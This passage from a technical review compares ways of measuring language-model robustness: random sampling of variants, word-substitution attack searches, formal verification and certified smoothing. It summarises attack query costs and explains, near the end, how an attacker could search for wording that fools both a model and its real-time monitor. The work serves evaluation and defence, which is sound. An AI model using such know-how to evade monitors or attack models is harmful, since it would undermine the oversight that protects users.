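or about 1.8 million for each of the two BERT checkpoints. On one graphics processor, an NVIDIA A5000, RoMA finished half the sentences within 15 minutes and all of them in under 36. That is at most 1.2 seconds per sentence. At this rate, the 67,000 SST-2 texts that took SALMAN 11 minutes would take RoMA about 22 hours, although the hardware may have differed and many of those texts are short fragments.

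Trying every possible typo took 615 to 660 minutes, at least 17 times as long as the word swaps. But a sentence with 100 letters has only 2.5 times as many possible typos as the maximum of 1,000 word-swap variants. Many sentences may have had too few similar words to reach that maximum, in which case the true number of word-swap runs was well below 1.8 million.

The number of variants needed depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to rule out, not on the size of the model. Lowering the upper bound on the flip rate from 0.3% to 0.03% takes ten thousand draws per sentence without a flip instead of a thousand, or about 18 million runs for all 1,821 sentences.

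Exact methods become impractical much sooner. Exact Count finished on six small networks, taking 4 to 13 minutes with two inputs and 44 to 62 minutes with five. RoMA took 7 to 8 minutes on each of the six, and Exact Count was faster on two of them. With ten inputs, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took 8 minutes. These input counts are inferred from the networks' labels.

RoMA needed between 10 and 16 minutes on the five collision-avoidance networks, where Exact Count also ran out of time. Its running time therefore grew somewhat, although Levy and colleagues describe it as about 8 minutes regardless of model size. It is odd that networks this small took so long when BERT processed 1,821 sentences in under 36 minutes. RoMA probably drew far more samples for the small networks, or spent most of the time on something other than running them.

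### Counting calls for free text

Free-text answers cost more because the evaluator needs several answers to each prompt. With 20 answers to the original and 20 to each of ten variants, the number of calls per input is

20 + 10 × 20 = 220

Sharing the 20 original answers among all ten comparisons saves 180 calls. But with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, keeping an 80% chance of detecting the same effect takes about 1.7 times as many answers per prompt, by Rauba and colleagues' approximation. That makes 34 answers to each of 11 prompts, or 374 calls.

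A chatbot call also takes more computation than a classifier run, because a classifier returns its scores after one pass over the text, while a chatbot generates its answer one token at a time. If each answer has 200 tokens, the 220 calls produce 44,000 tokens per input, and testing 1,821 inputs produces about 80 million.

Generating the 80 million tokens of answers would cost about $800 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Embedding them would cost between $1.60 and $10.40 at the prices that Rauba and colleagues list for January 2025. The statistics add little to this. For each variant, the program compares 40 answers, which form 780 pairs, and it can store their similarities and reuse them in every random split.

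Rauba and colleagues list the cost of embedding 50,000 variants as $2 to $13. Those totals correspond to 2,000 tokens per variant, but they assume only 200, so the cost should be $0.20 to $1.30. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that embeddings are cheap compared with the model's answers.

### A fast attack can need fewer runs than sampling

*PARSE* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared search methods for word-substitution attacks while keeping the list of allowed substitutes fixed. The table shows the results for TextCNN, a small, older classifier, on short reviews averaging 18 words and long ones averaging 136.

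| Search method | Queries per short review | Queries per long review | Success on long reviews | Time for 500 long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | 53 | 221 | 91.8% | 22 minutes |
| PARSE, widest search | 193 | 1,065 | 96.8% | 94 minutes |
| Greedy search | 287 | 3,327 | 96.4% | 7.6 hours |
| Particle swarm | 3,081 | 51,341 | 98.5% | 4.7 days |

Greedy search tries every allowed swap in the whole text before each replacement, while TextFooler ranks the words first and replaces them in that order. Longer texts offer more swaps and often require more replacements, so for a text seven times as long, greedy search needs about 12 times as many queries and word ranking needs only four times as many. PARSE searches groups of words together when their order in the ranking is unreliable. Particle swarm search keeps many altered texts at once and moves them towards the best ones found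 so far. With a larger list of substitutes, it had completed only 168 of 500 long reviews after a week.

The short reviews are about as long as the SST-2 sentences on which RoMA used up to 1,000 variants. A search that needs 53 queries therefore takes far fewer model runs than RoMA, and even greedy search takes fewer than RoMA. The extra runs for sampling are justified only if they are used to estimate how common failures are, which a search does not do.

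Sampled variants don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them all in parallel, whereas a search has to wait for the results of each step before it can choose the next.

The query count also leaves out the time spent generating candidates. On 500 short reviews with DistilBERT as the target, an attack called TextBugger took 107 seconds with 51 queries per review. Another attack, BAE, took 830 seconds with 58 queries per review, presumably because it runs BERT to propose each replacement.

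Searches also remain feasible on larger models. Xiao and colleagues ran BASFuzz on models with up to 70 billion parameters. But as with sampling, each query takes more compute as the model grows.

### People's time

Checking examples by hand can take longer than generating them. If an attack finds one adversarial example for each of 1,821 sentences and five people check each example, as in the construction of AdvGLUE, the checking takes about 51 person-hours at 20 seconds per judgement.

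Checking 385 randomly chosen variants is enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share that preserve the meaning. At the same rate, five people would need about 11 hours in total for this, whether the full set contains ten thousand variants or two million. The estimate applies only to the set as a whole, so someone who wants to rely on a particular sentence's score would still have to check that sentence's variants.

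SALMAN requires no such checking because it creates no variants. But its users must choose the dataset and the number of neighbours, and they need edited texts if they want to test whether the ranking works for their model.

### What carries over to the next version of a model?

Cheng and colleagues say SALMAN scores need to be computed only once, since the same ranking can guide both attacks and further training. This is true as long as the model stays the same. An update changes the hidden states, so the evaluator has to run every text through the new model and rebuild the graphs. For MNLI, that would take another 1.7 hours. The evaluator can reuse the input graph only if the update leaves everything up to the first layer's attention output unchanged.

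With RoMA or plain counting, an evaluator can store all 1.8 million variants and reuse them on a new version of the model, but has to run the new version on every one. Reusing the variants also makes the comparison between the two versions more precise, because it removes chance differences between two samples of variants.

For free text, an evaluator can reuse the old answers in a different test. Rauba and colleagues' method can compare two models on the same prompt, so an evaluator with 20 stored answers from the old version needs only 20 new calls per input to check whether the answers have shifted. This shows whether the update changed the answers, but finding out whether the new version is more stable when users reword the prompt takes all 220 calls again.

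Retesting a stored adversarial example takes one run. If the new version of the model passes, it may still fail on other wordings, and finding those requires a new search.

### Models that return only text

The SALMAN score and the token constraint bound both require hidden states, so neither can be computed for a model that returns only text, even with more computing. An open model could be used to produce the SALMAN ranking instead, and a much smaller one would also save computing, but the only evidence that rankings carry over between models comes from the small experiment on harmful requests.

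If the company also withholds confidence scores, RoMA and most word-substitution searches can't be used. Plain counting and the test by Rauba and colleagues still work. Their cost depends on the company's prices, and the time they take depends on how many requests it allows per minute.

The table compares the methods for a single input, except for the SALMAN score, which requires the evaluator to process a whole dataset before scoring any one text.

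| Method | Model runs per input | Other computation | Human time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMAN score | 1 | Building and pruning two graphs | Choosing the dataset and settings | Hidden states |
| Token constraint bound | 1 | One formula | Very little | Final hidden state and output matrix |
| RoMA | Up to 1,000 | Generating variants, fitting a curve | Checking a sample of variants | Confidence scores |
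| Plain counting, 0.3% bound | 1,000 | Generating variants | Checking a sample of variants | Text |
| Free-text test, ten variants | 220 generated answers | Embeddings and random splits | Checking variants, choosing an embedding and a minimum effect | Text |
| Word-ranking attack | About 30 to 80 for short reviews, 220 to 290 for long ones | Finding and filtering substitutes | Checking each example | Confidence scores |
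| Particle-swarm attack | About 2,500 to 4,400 for short reviews, 39,000 to 51,000 for long ones | Finding and filtering substitutes | Checking each example | Confidence scores |

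## Can an outside measurement replace the search for a worst case?

A random sample of variants can replace a search when the evaluator wants to know how often accidental changes cause failures. It can't show that no failure exists, which matters if someone may be looking for one. A search can find failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, but if it finds nothing, another search might still succeed. Only a proof can rule out failures, and proofs are available for small models and for systems that take a vote over many altered copies of the input.

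### One variant in a billion

Suppose a review has nine replaceable words, and each position has ten options, the original word and nine synonyms. This gives 10⁹, or a billion, versions, and exactly one of them flips the model's label. The chance that 1,000 random draws include that version is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million. For a 95% chance of seeing it, an evaluator would need about three billion random draws, three times as many runs as trying every version once.

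A search that uses confidence scores could find the same version in 81 runs if, at each position, the fatal synonym lowers the model's confidence in the original label more than the others do. The search can then try nine synonyms at each of the nine positions and keep the one that lowers confidence most. But if the confidence doesn't change until all nine fatal synonyms are in place, the search does no better than guessing.

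A failed search is therefore hard to interpret. A search doesn't draw its variants at random, so 1,000 queries without success don't even provide the 0.3% upper bound that 1,000 random draws would.

If customers altered this review a million times a day, with changes as random as those in the sample, they would produce the failing version about once every 1,000 days, but an attacker who has found that version can send it every second.

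### Two definitions that both contain a worst case

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, defines robustness against attacks separately from the stability of a model's output probabilities. Robustness against attacks is

AdvRobustness(f) = 1 − sup Risk(a, f), over all attacks a in a given family

Risk(a, f) is the share of inputs on which attack a makes the model f produce a harmful output, multiplied by a severity between 0 and 1. The supremum, sup, is the highest value that any attack in the family reaches. The stability measure is

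R_stab(f) = average over prompts x of [ 1 − sup D_T(x, x′) / C_max ], over all allowed changes x′ of x

D_T is the average difference between the model's next-token probabilities for the original prompt and for the changed prompt, taken over the T tokens of a reference answer. At each step, both prompts are followed by the same earlier tokens of the reference answer, so an early difference in wording doesn't carry over into later steps. C_max is the largest possible difference, which is 1 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms.

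Random sampling estimates neither AdvRobustness nor R_stab, because both depend on the most damaging case rather than the average one. An attack lowers AdvRobustness only if it produces a harmful output, whereas any shift in the probabilities can lower R_stab.

Averaging over tokens can hide a serious change. Suppose the reference answer has 100 tokens, and at one of them a typo in the prompt changes the model's prediction from "can" with probability 1 to "cannot" with probability 1. If the predictions at the other 99 tokens are unchanged, D_T is 0.01 and the prompt scores 0.99, although the advice has reversed.

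AdvRobustness can miss the worst case in a different way, because it averages over inputs before it picks the worst attack. If one attack breaks only the first of two inputs and another breaks only the second, each has a success rate of 50%. With a severity of 1, AdvRobustness is 0.5, yet an attacker who can choose the attack for each input always succeeds. Maloyan defines a separate measure for this kind of attacker. The gap appears in Raina and Gales's tests, where four attack programs together broke more film reviews than any one of them did alone.

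### When the attack success rate can stand in

Neither definition is easy to compute, so evaluators often report one minus the attack success rate. Maloyan works out what this figure means for a model that gives discrete answers, such as labels or verdicts. The target is R_class, the share of inputs for which no allowed change alters the answer. This is strict local robustness, averaged over inputs. One minus the success rate estimates an upper bound on R_class under four conditions:

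- The evaluator draws the inputs and the attacks independently at random from fixed distributions.
- An attack succeeds only if the answer belongs to a set of undesirable answers defined in advance.
- The model never gives such an answer to an unchanged input.
- Every attack stays within the allowed changes.

Under these conditions, each successful attack reveals an input that isn't robust, but an input that resists every attack tried may still be vulnerable to another. If the attacks succeed on 30% of inputs, R_class is at most 70%, apart from sampling error, and a better attack could lower that upper bound to 50% or less. If the model already gives undesirable answers to 5% of the unchanged inputs, some of the successes may not be due to the attack, and the upper bound rises from 70% to 75%.

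Maloyan's attack experiments don't meet the last condition, because they use prompt injections, which insert new instructions into a text and so go well beyond a small change. He acknowledges this and, for such attacks, proposes a curve fitted to data, which is an empirical guess and not a bound. A robustness estimate based on fixed tests can also fall once the adversary adapts to the model. In Maloyan's experiments, an adaptive attack had the highest success rate against four of five models, though by only four to six percentage points.

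### Why the stability measure is out of reach for closed models

To compute R_stab, an evaluator needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step, and must be able to make the model continue an answer from a fixed beginning. Maloyan notes that outsiders don't have this access to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which they can use only through the companies' interfaces. Even for an open model, the exact calculation requires trying every allowed change to every prompt.

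He made a rough attempt with GPT-4o-mini, whose interface returned the 20 most probable tokens at each step. He altered each of 20 prompts in five ways, such as inserting a word or changing the punctuation. The average R_stab was 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.139 across prompts. Only 5% of the changes left the full answer identical.

These numbers make the model look extremely unstable, but they are hard to interpret. The model wrote each answer freely instead of following a reference answer, so once two answers differ by one word, the comparison may line up unrelated tokens. This makes the model look less stable than it is. Testing only five of the possible changes and leaving out the less probable tokens both make it look more stable. An answer that differs by one comma also counts as changed, so the 5% figure is a poor measure of how often the advice changed.

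### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal verification can fully answer the worst-case question for a chosen set of changes. Levy and colleagues explain that a verifier normally returns either a proof that no change within distance ε alters the label or a specific change that does. Verification needs access to the model's internals, and in the worst case its computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

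Faster verifiers calculate a range that is certain to contain every output the model could produce for the allowed changes. If the original label has the highest score everywhere in that range, the model is robust at this input. If it doesn't, the proof fails, but the model may still be robust because the range also contains outputs that the model never produces.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) narrows these ranges for transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and the models behind chatbots. This is difficult because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both vary with the input. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is never larger than either number. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so k is a tight upper bound and q is a very loose one. If the two values are swapped,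 q becomes the tight bound.

Using the smaller bound at every point would be most precise, but the number of cases would grow exponentially as the calculation moves through the layers. An earlier method always used the same one of the two bounds, which is q in this example. The new program, BuFFeT, uses the mixture

qk ≤ (1 − α) · q + α · k, with α between 0 and 1

and adjusts α separately for each product until the proof succeeds or the program gives up. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can only cause a false alarm, never a false proof.

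The team tested BuFFeT on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. With six layers, BuFFeT proved robustness for distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. With one layer, the two methods were about equal, because looseness in the bounds builds up across layers.

Each proof covers every movement of one word's embedding within ε, including every synonym in that region. It doesn't cover changing two words at once, even if the verifier has proved each word safe separately. The tested models are far smaller than current chatbots, and they assign labels from a fixed list instead of writing text.

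A search remains useful alongside a verifier. If the verifier proves a sentence safe up to ε = 0.02 and a search finds a failure at 0.05, the true limit lies between the two. Better proofs and better searches narrow that range.

### Certified smoothing changes the system

Randomized smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee without analysing the model's internals. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and outputs the most common answer. *CluCERT* (2025) describes an earlier version for text that hides random words.

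Suppose the system shows a classifier only five randomly chosen words of a 20-word review, repeats this many times and takes a vote between "positive" and "negative". An attacker who replaces one word can influence only the copies in which that word is visible, which is 5/20, or a quarter of them. If "positive" wins more than 75% of the votes, no single replacement can push it below half. For two replaced words, the share of copies that show at least one of them is

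1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) = 44.7%

| Words replaced | Copies the attacker can influence | Share of votes needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | More than 75.0% |
| 2 | 44.7% | More than 94.7% |
| 3 | 60.1% | No share is enough |

The system can estimate the vote share from a random sample, and the guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty. This is the only case in which random sampling supports a worst-case claim. The guarantee applies only to the vote. The classifier on its own may still change its label after a single typo, so a company that tests the voting system but deploys the classifier alone has no guarantee.

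Voting also lowers accuracy, because five words out of 20 are often not enough to tell what a reviewer thought. The guarantee also covers every possible replacement, including "good" by "bad". If changing one word reverses the meaning of a review, a system with a guarantee against one-word changes will give both versions the same label, and one of them will be wrong.

*CluCERT* adapts smoothing to large language models and aims to reduce the computation needed to run them repeatedly. It first filters the input and then calculates, on the filtered text, how large a change the guarantee covers, so the filter becomes part of the system too. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, which is impractical for large models. It studies how the guarantee weakens with fewer copies, but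 its guarantees cover changes to images, not text.

### Ranking first, then searching

An evaluator who can't search every input could compute a score that takes little compute for each one, then search only the worst-ranked. Suppose a search would break 200 of 10,000 texts, and the evaluator can run 1,000 searches. Searching texts at random would find 20 of the 200 on average. If the worst-ranked tenth contains 60% of the breakable texts, searching that tenth would find 120 with the same number of searches, plus the compute needed for the scores.

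The remaining 80 are among the 9,000 texts that nobody searches. The report would describe those texts as stable based only on their scores. An attacker has no reason to follow the ranking and may well start with those texts.

The ranking's errors are also unlikely to be random. A score based on 1,000 random variants can't distinguish a text with one failing variant in a billion from a text with none, so both get the best rank. Raina and Gales found that different texts tend to be easy for different attack programs to break, so no single ranking can suit every attack. The closest test of the combined procedure is Cheng and colleagues' experiment with harmful requests. It supports using a ranking to find failures sooner, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest of the ranked texts unsearched.

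A partial remedy is to run some searches on texts drawn at random from the unsearched group. In the example, 300 such searches would find between two and three failures on average and would have about a 7% chance of finding none. If they found none, we could be 95% confident only that at most 90 of the 9,000 texts are breakable. The random searches also test the score, because if they succeed about as often as searches on the worst-ranked texts, the ranking isn't helping.

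### Which method for which risk?

For accidental noise, random sampling is better than a worst-case search, provided that the evaluator samples typos and rewordings about as often as users produce them. A search would exaggerate the danger because it reports an extremely rare failure in the same way as one that happens every day.

To compare two models, the evaluator can run both on the same stored variants and count the changed answers. Comparing attack success rates requires large samples and the same attacks, number of queries and definition of success for both models. Maloyan used 200 prompts per model and measured success rates of 45.7% for GPT-4 and 42.9% for Claude 3 Opus, each with a margin of error of nearly seven points. He calculates that with independent samples of this size, the difference between models must be at least about 14 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

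The ranking of models can also depend on the error rate the evaluator chooses. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, set an error rate, such as 50%, and look for the smallest change to a dataset that produces it. The change can reword questions or give more weight to the ones a model finds difficult. Another language model generates rewordings until the tested model fails, so this measure also relies on a search. The ranking of the eight older open models they compared changed with the chosen error rate and with the relative penalties for rewording and reweighting, and it often differed from the ranking by attack success rate. As printed, their formula gives a larger penalty to a rewording that stays closer to the original, which is puzzling because they describe the opposite.

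A monitor must decide while the user waits, which usually leaves no time to search for a worst case. Testing a few random variants of a message can show whether the answer changes easily. It may also expose some attacks, if their carefully chosen wording stops working when a word changes. But an attacker who can see which messages get through can search for a wording that fools both the model and the monitor.

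To test a model against deliberate attack, the evaluator needs a search that adapts to the model, or a proof if the model is small enough. Voting with a guarantee is an option if the operator can afford to run the model thousands of times per message. A search that finds nothing is meaningful only when reported with the limits on the simulated attacker, which Maloyan lists as knowledge of the model, number of queries, computing power and time. His adaptive attack used up to 1,000 model calls per attempt, and a real attacker may be willing to pay for a million calls.
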